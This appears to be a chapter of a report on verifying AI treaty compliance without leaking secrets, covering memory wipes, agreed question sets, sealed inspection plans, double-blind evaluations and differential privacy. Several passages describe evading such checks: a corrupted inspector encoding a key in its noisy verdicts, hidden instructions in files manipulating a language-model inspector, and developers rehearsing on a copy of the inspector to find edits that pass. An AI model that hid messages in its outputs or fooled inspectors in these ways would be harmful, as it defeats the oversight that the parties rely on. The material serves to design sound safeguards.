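Suppose the treaty partner's computer has examined records inside the developer's facility for a year, and the partner wants it back to check for tampering. The developer needs proof that the computer no longer holds any of the developer's secrets.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a report from the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method that does not require the developer to trust the computer. The report is about wiping an AI developer's own cluster, but the same steps would apply here with the roles reversed:

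1. The developer sends a random number, from which the computer calculates enough data to fill its entire memory.
2. The developer asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the replies.
3. If the computer has kept a secret in one of those locations, it has to recalculate the missing data, which takes too long.

In the tests, samdorey allowed one millisecond for a reply. In that time the processor could carry out about 40,900 steps of the calculation, but recalculating a missing item would take at least 65,536.

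From tests on Nvidia H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping everything except the disks in one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours. A disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 megabytes a second over a full terabyte. An inspector without disks would be much quicker to wipe.

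The computer also has to fill all its memory at once, or it could move a secret from one part to another during the test. It could also hide data on a neighbouring machine, unless the developer disconnects the two or can detect the extra delay. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing alone can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

The method cannot overwrite all of the memory, because some has to hold the operating system and drivers. samdorey thinks this remainder could be less than one gibibyte, or about 8.6 billion bits. That is about a thousandth of the size of the 8-trillion-bit model in the earlier example, but it is enough for 33 million 256-bit keys. A wipe can therefore show that the computer no longer holds a complete copy of a large model, but it cannot show that a key or a training recipe is gone. To protect those, the developer would have to keep the computer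 or destroy it.

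## Agreed question sets and what questions reveal about the asker

Deleting records and wiping computers won't protect a developer's secrets if its treaty partner can ask the inspector for them. To prevent this, the two sides can use an agreed question set, which is a list of queries, each with its permitted answers, that both accept before the inspector opens any files. The list limits what the partner can learn, but it also shows the developer what the partner wants to know.

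### One agreed question about the limit

Suppose the partner again knows only that the developer's largest run took between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and considers all sizes in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The treaty limit is 10^26 operations, and the run actually took 6 × 10^25.

| What the partner may ask | Range left after truthful answers | Top divided by bottom | Bits learned |
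|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the run exceeded 10^26 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Four thresholds of its own choice | 4.87 × 10^25 to 7.50 × 10^25 | 1.54 | 4 |
| Ten thresholds of its own choice | 5.962 × 10^25 to 6.002 × 10^25 | 1.007 | 10 |

The partner learns from the answer to the agreed question whether the developer complied, but can't tell a run of 10^24 operations from one almost a hundred times as large.

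A fixed list prevents an adaptive threshold search, but a long enough list can contain all the thresholds the search would need. The developer should therefore insist that every question correspond to a clause of the treaty, so that one of its possible answers would mean a breach. A run above 10^26 is a breach, but a run above 5 × 10^25 may be legal, so a question about the lower figure doesn't belong on the list.

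### Pricing the answers

A developer that sees the questions in advance can estimate how much each answer would be worth to a rival. In the earlier example, a question that splits 16 training recipes into two groups of eight saves the rival $40 million on average. Suppose the treaty forbids only one of the 16. The developer can propose a narrower question, whether it used the forbidden recipe. That question saves the rival about $9 million on average, and only $5 million if the answer is "no". Either question would reveal a violation if a "yes" to the broader one led to a further check.

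Estimating the leakage from each question separately can be misleading, because two harmless answers may reveal a secret together, for example if the partner subtracts one total from another. With a fixed list of questions, the developer can look for such combinations before signing.

The developer can also run the inspector on its own files to see which verdicts the partner would receive. This is useful for finding errors, but if the developer objects to a question only after seeing an embarrassing answer, the objection reveals the answer, just as a refusal during the inspection would. The developer should decide which questions to accept before it looks at the true answers, by considering every answer the partner thinks possible.

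### A signed plan for the inspector

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) describes a prototype that enforces such an agreement. In its main example, an AI company (the requesting party) wants to check its customers' conversations for dangerous uses. The customers (the inspected parties) worry that the company could use the same software to look for political opinions by changing only the description of what to flag.

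1. The two sides write a plan, which lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either a short program or an instruction to a named open model, and both sides sign all of it.
2. A trusted execution environment creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The company encrypts the conversations with the public key and stores them in a form it cannot read.
3. The company submits a query. A model inside the sealed environment compares the query with the signed policy and marks it valid or invalid. An invalid query never runs.
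4. The inspector decrypts the conversations and runs a valid query on them.
5. A filter written as ordinary deterministic code searches the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size. After a final policy check, the company receives the result.

A companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026), adds that any change of scope requires new signatures from both sides.

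In the demonstration, a user uploads a batch of her own messages, and the company may ask only what percentage of them concern work rather than personal matters. The company receives only the totals, with a minimum group size of three. A batch of 100 messages has at most 101 possible splits, so the result can leak at most 6.7 bits.

The check in step 3 uses only the query and the policy, so a rejection reveals nothing about the conversations. The filter in step 5 does depend on the conversations, so if it withholds a figure, the company may infer that a group had one or two members.

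The scope check would be the weakest part of the plan in a treaty inspection. A policy that allowed "questions about compliance with the compute limit" might well admit an entire threshold search, because a language model would classify each question as reasonable. It would be safer to write the exact questions into the plan and have a simple program reject any query that doesn't match one of them character for character.

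For repeated audits, Rinberg suggests releasing a very small output, such as one bit a week. The deterministic filter enforces this limit even if the model inside misbehaves. One bit a week adds up to at most 52 bits a year, compared with 80 bits for a single session of Agentic Witnessing.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in real sealed hardware, but it isn't ready for use. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and Rinberg acknowledges that no determined adversary has tested it.

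### Appeals as a way to probe

An inspector that gives one-word verdicts will sometimes be wrong. Rinberg argues that a party wrongly accused of a violation should normally be able to find evidence that clears it, and gives it a limited time to appeal in one of two ways. It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error, and show that the inspector no longer reports a violation. Or it can propose a second question whose answer explains the first answer, for example by establishing that a suspicious name belongs to one of its own products. The inspector evaluates both kinds of appeal under instructions that both sides have signed.

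Rinberg thinks the inspector can be more suspicious, and so miss fewer violations, because innocent parties can clear themselves. But a guilty party can use the same procedure to search for an edit that fools the inspector. Suppose each altered version of a damning log has a 5% chance of passing. A guilty party allowed twenty appeals would have a 64% chance of getting at least one version through, compared with about 10% if allowed only two.

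Rinberg's remedy is a public ledger that nobody can erase. It records every appeal, including rejected ones, and every rejected query, with a summary of a few words for each successful appeal. The ledger would show many failures if a developer kept trying for a "pass", but only an occasional correction if the developer was honest.

The ledger is much less effective against a developer who practises in private. The inspector uses an open model, so the developer can try thousands of edits on its own copy and submit only the one that works, and the ledger would show a single successful appeal. A better safeguard is to limit what an appeal may change. If the parties recorded fingerprints of the training logs before the inspection, the developer could explain an entry but could not replace it without evidence from another source.

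Appeals also release information. If the inspector raises a false alarm about a code name, the developer may have to reveal that the name belongs to an unannounced product. A requesting party could exploit this by proposing questions that are likely to cause false alarms. The summaries in the ledger are risky too, because a language model writes them after reading private material and anyone can read them. A summary of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 78 bits, almost as much as a full session of forty verdicts. Choosing the summary from a list of eight standard reasons would reduce this to 3 bits. The parties should also count every appeal and its outcome towards the total leakage.

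### What a question tells the developer

Questions also leak information to the developer. For example, the partner might ask about one computing cluster on one weekend. If the developer has 50 clusters and had thought every combination of cluster and weekend in the year equally likely to attract suspicion, it would learn 11.3 bits from the question. If the partner's source was an informant, the developer could then look for that person and move its next secret training job elsewhere.

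Agentic Witnessing protects the developer's files much better than it protects the partner's questions. The developer's computers supply each file the inspector requests, so the developer can see when the inspector opens the power records of the suspected cluster. Agentic Witnessing also lists all the questions in the final report, which it encrypts so that only the developer can read it.

States face the same problem when they have secret evidence that another state has broken an agreement. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Revealing the evidence can help punish the violator, but it also lets others adapt in ways that hurt the state that revealed it. When the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won diplomatic support but exposed how it collected intelligence. An internal memo the following March warned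 that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept them to itself.

A disclosure does little harm if the other side can't adapt. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a country that learns a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but cannot afford to move them underground. Similarly, a developer can't easily hide a huge data centre after learning that a satellite has photographed it, but it can quickly dismiss an informant. The partner should therefore worry more about questions based on human sources than about those based on satellite images.

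Removing sensitive details from evidence before sharing it often fails, because other states may need those details to act on the evidence and may suspect manipulation without them. An inspection is somewhat easier, because the partner only has to direct the inspector to the right place and doesn't have to prove its suspicion. However, the location may be the detail the partner wants to hide.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an international organisation act as a vault, which receives secret evidence, checks it and publishes only a conclusion. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they studied intelligence sharing with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) statistically and found that better protection of secrets at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. A sealed inspector could similarly receive the partner's evidence without passing it to the developer.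 However, the vault gives well-informed states more influence, because they decide which violations to report to it.

### The double-blind evaluation

When an inspection tests how a model behaves, the questions need protection because they can end up in the model's training data, deliberately or by accident. One study cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models.

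*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights and without Google seeing the test prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which then used its own. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had rehearsed the method in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

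AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore prompts tried to elicit content that would be harmful in a local context. The method works as follows:

1. One party starts a sealed environment on a rented graphics processor. Its only special power is that it can switch the machine off.
2. Each party checks the signed fingerprint of the software. If they need to, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test so that each can write compatible code.
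3. Each uploads its secret material and its code in encrypted form.
4. Each reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The environment runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have agreed on.

The review in step 4 is difficult because the code may also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues allow a party to black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the environment. The other side then knows that the hidden code cannot copy its secrets out, without knowing exactly what the code does.

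In the AVERI test, this protection was incomplete. Gemini's software contained proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace in time, so nobody could check all of it this way, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that its fingerprint matched, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Sealed hardware normally protects a customer unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company also owned the model under test, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests.

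The technical report gives no test scores. It is good evidence that organisations with valuable secrets will agree to such an arrangement, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a developer determined to see the questions. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

The test also did little to limit what the evaluators learned about the model, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded its full responses. A treaty inspection would need a filter that released only a verdict. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to this, in which an auditor and a regulator agree on the test and a sealed environment publishes one overall result. With 500 pass-or-fail prompts, the number of passes can take 501 values, so publishing it reveals at most about 9 bits of information. The prototype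 ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as using a graphics processor, though suitable hardware would reduce that considerably.

### Sealed, random and decoy questions

The partner could protect its suspicions in the same way by encrypting a question so that only the inspector can read it. The inspector would check that the question was within the agreed scope, and the developer would learn only that it had answered a valid query. But the developer couldn't judge how much an answer would reveal without seeing the question, so it would have to assume the worst and rely on the limit of one bit per answer and a cap on the number of encrypted questions.

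The inspector's file requests could still reveal the question. One solution is to copy all the files into the sealed environment first. This would have been easy in Rowstron's test, where the 21 repositories total about 390 megabytes, but it would be impractical for all of a large developer's training data. For large collections, the inspector could read the same selection of files for every question.

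To discourage abuse, the partner could also give the developer a fingerprint of each sealed question and reveal the question a year later. The developer could then check that the question was proper, and by then the suspicion behind it might no longer be sensitive.

Random selection is another way to keep the choice of questions from revealing what the partner suspects. The parties could publish a list of 1,000 acceptable questions and randomly draw 40 for each inspection. The developer could then assess in advance how much the answers to the whole list might leak. Both sides must contribute to the draw so that neither can control it. A violation that only one question would reveal has a 4% chance of discovery in each inspection, or 39% over twelve inspections. If 20 of the questions would reveal it, the chance is 56% in a single inspection. But random selection makes no use of the partner's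 intelligence, because a question about the suspected cluster is no more likely to be drawn than any other.

Decoy questions let the partner check a suspicion while partly hiding it from the developer. The partner asks about the suspected cluster and nine others, so the developer has only a one in ten chance of guessing which one matters. If the partner received all ten verdicts, it could learn up to 10 bits instead of one, so the inspector should answer all ten questions internally and release only the verdict the partner chose in a sealed message.

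The decoys have to be as plausible as the real question, and the partner should reuse the same ones each time. Suppose the partner asks about the same suspected cluster in three inspections, each time with nine new decoys drawn at random from the other 49. On average, only 0.3 decoys would appear in all three, so the developer could usually identify the suspected cluster. Asking about all 50 clusters every time would completely hide which one the partner suspects, but the inspection would take longer.

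### Evasion and unforeseen violations

The main objection to an agreed list of questions is that a dishonest developer will plan around it. The developer can split a large run in two to stay under a limit on single runs, or rehearse the inspection on its own copy of the inspector.

The harm from publishing a question depends on what a developer has to do to pass. Publishing a question about total computing power does little harm if the inspector can measure the answer from hardware records that the developer can't alter, just as drivers who know the speed limit still have to slow down to obey it. Publication is much more dangerous when the verdict depends on how the developer words its documents or how a model responds to a known test, so those questions are the most worth sealing.

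Rinberg suggests making rehearsal harder by having the inspector choose at random among several models when it starts. A trick that worked on only one of five models would fail four times out of five. Each side could also install its own secret filter to detect hidden instructions in the files. The other side would have to accept a program it can't read, so the filter should only be able to read the data and return a very short answer.

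A stronger reply is to fix the evidence before choosing the questions. In Agentic Witnessing, the developer fingerprints every file before the first question arrives, so it cannot rewrite a file in response. Cankaya's random checks on past records extend this protection over time. If the parties add a question in June about models trained in several stages, the inspector can apply it to records from January. A developer that falsified its records in January would have had to anticipate that question. This works only if the developer recorded the relevant facts, so the parties should agree to keep more kinds of records than the current questions require.

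Rinberg proposes that a human auditor, such as a METR employee, come up with new questions by visiting the company and studying its systems, then turn the most useful ones into automatic checks. The auditor would return periodically to look for more questions and to confirm that the existing checks still cover the company's real operations. Without such visits, a developer could run the agreed checks on one system and do its forbidden training on another.

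Nuclear inspectors had to make a similar change after several states concealed nuclear work. The IAEA put more effort into finding hidden activities and less into routine checks of declared ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to investigate on site. It therefore considers sharing intelligence essential despite the risks to both. For AI inspections, this suggests that routine questions should leave room for a few prompted by intelligence.

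Human visits weaken the secrecy that the automated inspector was meant to provide. A person who spends a week reading a developer's code may learn far more than they would from 52 one-bit verdicts. Rival states would probably accept only visitors from a neutral body, and might restrict them to proposing questions without explaining what they saw.

The developer could also refuse to sign a new question because it would expose a violation. If every addition needs both signatures, a cheating developer can block such questions indefinitely. The treaty could instead let the neutral body add a few questions a year without the developer's consent, provided that each corresponds to a clause of the treaty and has a one-word answer. The developer would lose its veto over these questions, but it would know in advance how many bits they could reveal.

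## Adding noise to verdicts: differential privacy

An agreed question set limits what the treaty partner can ask, but the partner still gets an exact answer to every question in the set. The inspector could add random noise to its answers so that no verdict proves anything about a single item in the files. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of how much protection the noise gives. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google among the organisations that use differential privacy. The method can protect one person's record or one document well, but it does much less to protect a developer's trade secrets.

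### A verdict that is sometimes false

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, consider two collections of data, x and x′, that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs S,

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, and at ε = 1 one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7. These limits hold whatever else the adversary knows or later finds out.

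Dwork and Roth explain why such a guarantee requires randomness. Suppose a deterministic inspector gives different verdicts on two collections. If the first collection is turned into the second by changing one record at a time, the verdict must change at some step. An adversary who knew every record except the one changed at that step would learn something about that record from the verdict.

The simplest method, randomised response, comes from surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer matches the truth three times in four, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If 40% of a large group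 say "yes", the true share is about 30%.

An inspector that can answer only "pass" or "fail" could use the same method, giving the true verdict with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite verdict otherwise.

| ε | Chance that a verdict is true | Average number of false verdicts in 40 | Most that one verdict can multiply the odds of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 19 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10.8 | 2.7 |
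| 2 | 88.1% | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.4 | About 100 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.04 | About 1,000 |

At ε = 1, each verdict leaks at most 0.55 bits of min-entropy, so the maximum leakage from forty verdicts falls from 40 bits to about 22. But more than a quarter of the verdicts are false. A survey can tolerate that error rate because it averages over many people, while a treaty partner wants to know about one developer.

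### Why a repeated question should get its old answer

If the inspector draws fresh noise each time, the partner can ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. At ε = 1, the majority is right 98.9% of the time after 21 answers and 99.1% after 23.

Differential privacy tracks this loss by adding up the epsilons of separate answers, a rule called composition. After 23 answers the total is 23, so the answers together could multiply the odds of a violation by up to e^23, or almost 10 billion, which is practically no protection. A looser definition allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the stated limit. The total ε can then grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but this helps only when each answer has a small ε.

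A better solution is for the inspector to store its first noisy answer and return it whenever the partner repeats the question. Dwork and Roth point out that the noise then doesn't need to grow with the number of repetitions. They suggest treating near-repetitions similarly. If someone asks how many people in a medical database have a certain trait, and then how many people not named X have it, the reply to the second question can be that the asker already knows the approximate answer.

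The inspector has to recognise a repeated question to do this, which is hard if the partner can reword it but easy if both sides have agreed on the exact wording. Someone also has to keep the old answers, because an inspector like Rowstron's retains nothing between sessions. Stored answers also go out of date. If the partner wants a new answer every month, a year of answers at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 12 for any fact that stays the same throughout.

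Noise also lets a corrupted inspector hide a message in its verdicts. It could choose its supposedly random errors to encode a key, and the verdicts would look like those of an honest inspector. To prevent this, each side could supply a secret random number, and a short program in the sealed hardware could combine the two to generate the noise. Neither side should see the result, because the partner could use it to remove the noise and the developer could use it to predict which violations the noise would hide.

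### Noise on the count instead of the verdict

Randomised response adds noise after the inspector has decided whether the developer complied. When a rule sets a limit on a count, the inspector can do much better by adding noise to the count before comparing it with the limit.

Suppose the rule allows the developer's model to give dangerous help in at most 1,000 conversations a month. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most 1, so the inspector can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero, and the chance that the noise exceeds t/ε in either direction is e^-t. The inspector can then compare the noisy count with 1,000 without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee also covers anything calculated from a differentially private output.

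If the true count is 990 and ε is 1, the inspector wrongly reports "fail" about once in 44,000 inspections. Randomised response with the same ε would be wrong 27% of the time. Adding noise to the count causes frequent errors only when the true count is near the limit. At a true count of 999, for instance, the verdict is wrong 18% of the time.

This works only if the inspector judges each conversation separately. If a language model reads them all together, a single conversation containing hidden instructions could change its judgement of hundreds of others. The count could then change by far more than 1, and the noise would be too small to hide the change.

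### Charging only for failures

With ordinary composition, forty noisy counts use up forty times as much of the privacy budget, meaning the total ε that the parties allow, as one count. The sparse vector technique avoids most of this cost when nearly all the counts are below the limit. Dwork and Roth's version works as follows:

1. The inspector adds noise of scale 2/ε to the limit and keeps the noisy limit secret.
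2. For each question, it counts the relevant records and adds fresh noise of scale 4/ε.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy limit, it reports "pass" and takes the next question.
4. Otherwise it reports "fail" and stops.

The whole sequence is ε-differentially private, however many passes come before the failure. To continue until the c-th failure, the inspector restarts the procedure after each failure, with the privacy parameter set to ε/c for each run. The partner can choose each question based on earlier answers. The saving resembles the lower limit on bits for sessions with few failures, but here it comes from the noise.

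With a total ε of 1, Dwork and Roth's bounds guarantee a 95% chance that all forty verdicts are right if every count before the last is at least 59 below the limit and the last is at least 59 away from it. For 1,000 questions, the margin is 85. Adding separate noise to every count would require margins of 267 for forty questions and 9,903 for 1,000 to give the same guarantee. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes the same advantage in terms of data, putting the number of records needed at roughly the square root of the number of failures, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of questions.

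This suits routine inspections of large collections, where a compliant developer would be far below every limit. It is useless for a rule that forbids even one violation, because a margin of 59 could hide dozens of them.

The technique is also easy to get wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions, including their own, and found that only two provided the promised protection, though some of the faulty ones had come with proofs. Three had no finite ε, two because they set no limit on the number of failures and one because it released the noisy count along with each failure. The remaining version added too little noise, so with ten permitted failures its true ε was 15.25 times the stated one.

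A computer-checked proof is therefore worth having, and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides one for a version in which the questions do not depend on earlier answers. That restriction would be acceptable for an agreed list of questions. Lyu and colleagues also found that when all the questions are known beforehand, another method, the exponential mechanism, is better at picking out those with the highest counts. But it always picks some questions, so the inspector would still have to check whether their counts exceeded the limit.

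### One record or the whole project

Differential privacy hides the contribution of any one record while letting people learn about the collection as a whole. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a loss of privacy because the premium would have risen whether or not that smoker took part.

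A developer's trade secrets are often facts about the whole collection of records. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) warn in *Attribute Privacy* that such facts can leak even when an analyst applies differential privacy correctly. Suppose the log of the developer's largest training run has 10,000 entries, each recording an equal share of the 6 × 10^25 operations. If each entry counts as a record, and no entry can be larger than these, noise at ε = 1 would be just large enough to hide one entry. The partner could still learn the run's total size to within 0.03% with 95% confidence, far more precisely than with the ten-question threshold search.

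Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once, but a procedure that is ε-differentially private for one record is only kε-differentially private for a group of k, so protection weakens as the group grows. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, 200,000 of them from one publisher. At ε = 0.01, the inspector can report the number of documents from that publisher and, 95% of the time, be off by no more than about 300. Each document is well protected, but the ε for the publisher's documents as a group is 2,000, and the report reveals the business relationship with the publisher. Reducing the group's ε to 1 would require noise of scale 200,000, as large as the count.

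Dwork and Roth consider this weakening appropriate, because a useful survey should give different results if every cancer patient in it were replaced with a healthy teenager. In an inspection, however, replacing the whole project may be exactly the change the developer wants to hide.

Codebases have the same problem. A training recipe may appear in the code, the configuration files, the logs and the engineers' notes, so hiding the effect of any one file does not hide the recipe. Bai and colleagues describe a similar problem with infectious diseases, where other people's medical records may reveal the illness of a patient whose own record is missing.

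The parties could define a record more broadly, for example by treating a whole training run as one record. But a developer may have only a dozen large runs, too few for the others to mask any one of them. Noise strong enough to hide a particular run would also hide whether that run broke the limit, which may be what the inspector needs to find out.

Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to cover company secrets, state secrets and the privacy of people in the data. Differential privacy is well suited to protecting those people, but a guarantee for individual messages may be too weak for a customer who sent 500, because an ε of 0.01 per message becomes an ε of 5 for the customer.

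### Pufferfish privacy

Pufferfish privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed in 2012, lets the developer specify which facts to protect. The developer lists pairs of statements that the partner should not be able to tell apart, such as "the data came from publisher A" and "the data came from publisher B". It also specifies a set of beliefs that the partner might hold about the data beforehand. For every pair of statements s1 and s2, every possible belief θ and every output v, the procedure must satisfy

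Pr[M(Data) = v | s1, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = v | s2, θ],

and the same with s1 and s2 exchanged. An output can therefore change the odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε.

This definition fits the treaty example well. The developer could list every pair of run sizes below the limit of 10^26 operations and leave out pairs on opposite sides of it, since the inspection is meant to tell those apart. A truthful answer to the question about 10^26 then satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and no added noise, because the answer is "no" for every size below the limit. A truthful answer about 5 × 10^25 would violate the definition for every finite ε, because it distinguishes 4 × 10^25 from 6 × 10^25 with certainty.

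However, Pufferfish does not guarantee that repeated outputs are safe. Bai and colleagues construct a procedure that outputs the true dataset next to a decoy. In their example, the secret is whether statement A or statement B is true. The procedure draws the decoy at random from datasets for which the other statement holds, and always lists the A dataset first. One output reveals nothing about which statement is true. But if the procedure runs again with a new decoy, the true dataset is probably the one that appears both times. Similarly, an inspector who repeats a question about a suspected computing cluster with new decoy questions each time reveals which cluster is suspected.

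Bai and colleagues prove that preventing such failures requires conditions much like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting from a differentially private procedure and adding more noise, by lowering ε, the more strongly the secret influences the rest of the data. The guarantee depends on the developer's list of beliefs the partner might hold, so it may not cover a partner who has learned something else from an informant.

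### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues adapt Pufferfish to properties of a whole dataset, and distinguish two cases:

- Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the data that the owner holds. For example, a hospital may want to hide what share of its own patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population.
- Distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the source of the data. For example, the demographics of the people a company targets may reveal its marketing strategy.

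Removing the sensitive column is not enough, because other columns may be correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues instead add noise according to how much the secret affects the released figure. One of their methods works for averages and similar figures when the data are at least approximately normally distributed. Another needs a model of how the attributes depend on one another. A more general method can require an exponential number of calculations. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) makes fewer assumptions, requiring known distributions only for the sensitive properties.

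These methods could help hide the mixture of sources in a training dataset. They are a poor fit for a codebase or a single training run, because Zhang and colleagues assume many independent records with the same attributes, and files that engineers wrote to work together are not independent.

Noise can still make a threshold search for the size of a run less precise. The inspector could add noise to the size once and use the noisy figure to answer every question, so the search would find only that figure. Suppose it adds Laplace noise of scale 0.1 to the base-10 logarithm of the size. Half the time, the noisy figure would be wrong by a factor of more than 1.17. But the developer's legal run of 6 × 10^25 would appear to break the limit 5% of the time, and the inspector would miss an illegal run of 1.2 × 10^26 23% of the time. Allowing only the question about the limit protects the size better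 and avoids these errors.

### False accusations, missed violations and deniability

Noise harms verification most when violations are rare. If one check in a hundred involves a violation, randomised response at ε = 1 misses 27% of the violations, and 97% of its "fail" verdicts are false.

The inspector could reduce false accusations by reporting "fail" less often, but it would then miss even more violations. When one record makes the difference between compliance and violation, the definition of differential privacy requires that

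detection rate ≤ e^ε × false accusation rate.

At ε = 1, an inspector that falsely accuses 1% of compliant developers can catch at most 2.7% of violators. Catching 90% requires an ε of at least 4.5.

Deniability protects a survey participant, but in an inspection it also protects a cheater. In forty checks at ε = 1, an honest developer receives 10.8 "fail" verdicts on average, and a developer with one violation receives 11.2. The cheater can plausibly blame any "fail" verdict on the noise. An honest developer may have to open its files to investigators to show that an accusation was false.

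More data can sometimes compensate for noise. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives, up to constant factors, the number of randomly chosen records a differentially private test needs to tell two possibilities apart. That number depends greatly on which two possibilities are being compared.

Suppose the inspector has to tell whether a model refuses 49.5% or 50.5% of a certain kind of request. For a gap of α, an ordinary test needs about 1/α² records, and a private one needs about 1/α² + 1/(αε). With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the privacy noise raises the number only from 10,000 to 11,000, because chance variation between records already requires a large sample.

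Suppose the inspector has to tell whether none of the records break the rule or a fraction α = 1% of them do. An ordinary test needs about 1/α records, or 100, because a single bad record is enough to show that the rule was broken. A private test with ε = 0.1 needs about 1/(αε), or 1,000, because no single record may have much effect on the verdict, so the test has to find roughly ten bad records instead of one. If the noise were added to each record instead of to the total, the test would need about a million records.

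Looser versions of differential privacy can change these figures only by constant factors, according to *Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation* (2022). Extra sampling doesn't help if there is only one violation to find, such as a single forbidden training run. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to checking how often a model misbehaves than whether a developer has ever broken a rule.

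### Noise in AI auditing so far

The systems closest to a noisy inspector summarise how people use chatbots. *Urania* (2025) uses a language model to extract keywords from conversations, then applies differentially private methods to group the conversations and count the keywords. Its privacy guarantee holds even if the language model malfunctions, which matters for an inspector that a hidden instruction might manipulate. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that a system could still leak private records despite several layers of informal protection, including a language model that checked for privacy problems.

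*SHIP* (October 2026) also extracts structured findings from large collections of text under differential privacy. It describes a Google system that is even closer to a confidential inspection, because language models summarise the conversations inside trusted execution environments and differential privacy protects the combined results. All these systems look for patterns across many users, so they protect records about individuals but reveal facts about the whole collection.

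Researchers have also used differential privacy in audits of whether models treat groups fairly. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that earlier work of this kind protected the auditor's queries but not the audited organisation's data, and proposes a method that protects the people in that data. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (July 2026), Burnat and Davidson cautioned that the use of privacy budgets in official statistics was not evidence that anyone had deployed differentially private audits for harms from AI.

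Burnat and Davidson also identify a way for developers to exploit the noise. An auditor with a fixed total ε has to divide it among several measurements, and measurements given a smaller share are noisier. A developer that knows how the auditor divides ε can concentrate on fixing the problems that the auditor measures well and neglect the others.

In their example, a model causes three kinds of harm, each starting at a level of 1, and society considers one of them three times as serious as the others. If the auditor divides its ε and its capacity for follow-up investigations equally, the developer reduces each harm to 0.84. If the auditor devotes 80% of its ε and 60% of its investigations to the most serious harm, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and leaves the others at 0.95. The total harm, weighted by seriousness, is about 5% lower than under the equal split, but people affected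 by the less serious harms are worse off.

Burnat and Davidson then had an algorithm choose the division by predicting how the developer would respond. In simulations where some harms mattered more than others, this reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 20% to 44% compared with an equal division. They did not test whether real developers respond this way. A treaty partner could remove part of the incentive by keeping its plans for follow-up investigations secret, but the developer would still need to know how the ε was divided to judge how well its records were protected.

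## Setting a query budget: detection against leakage

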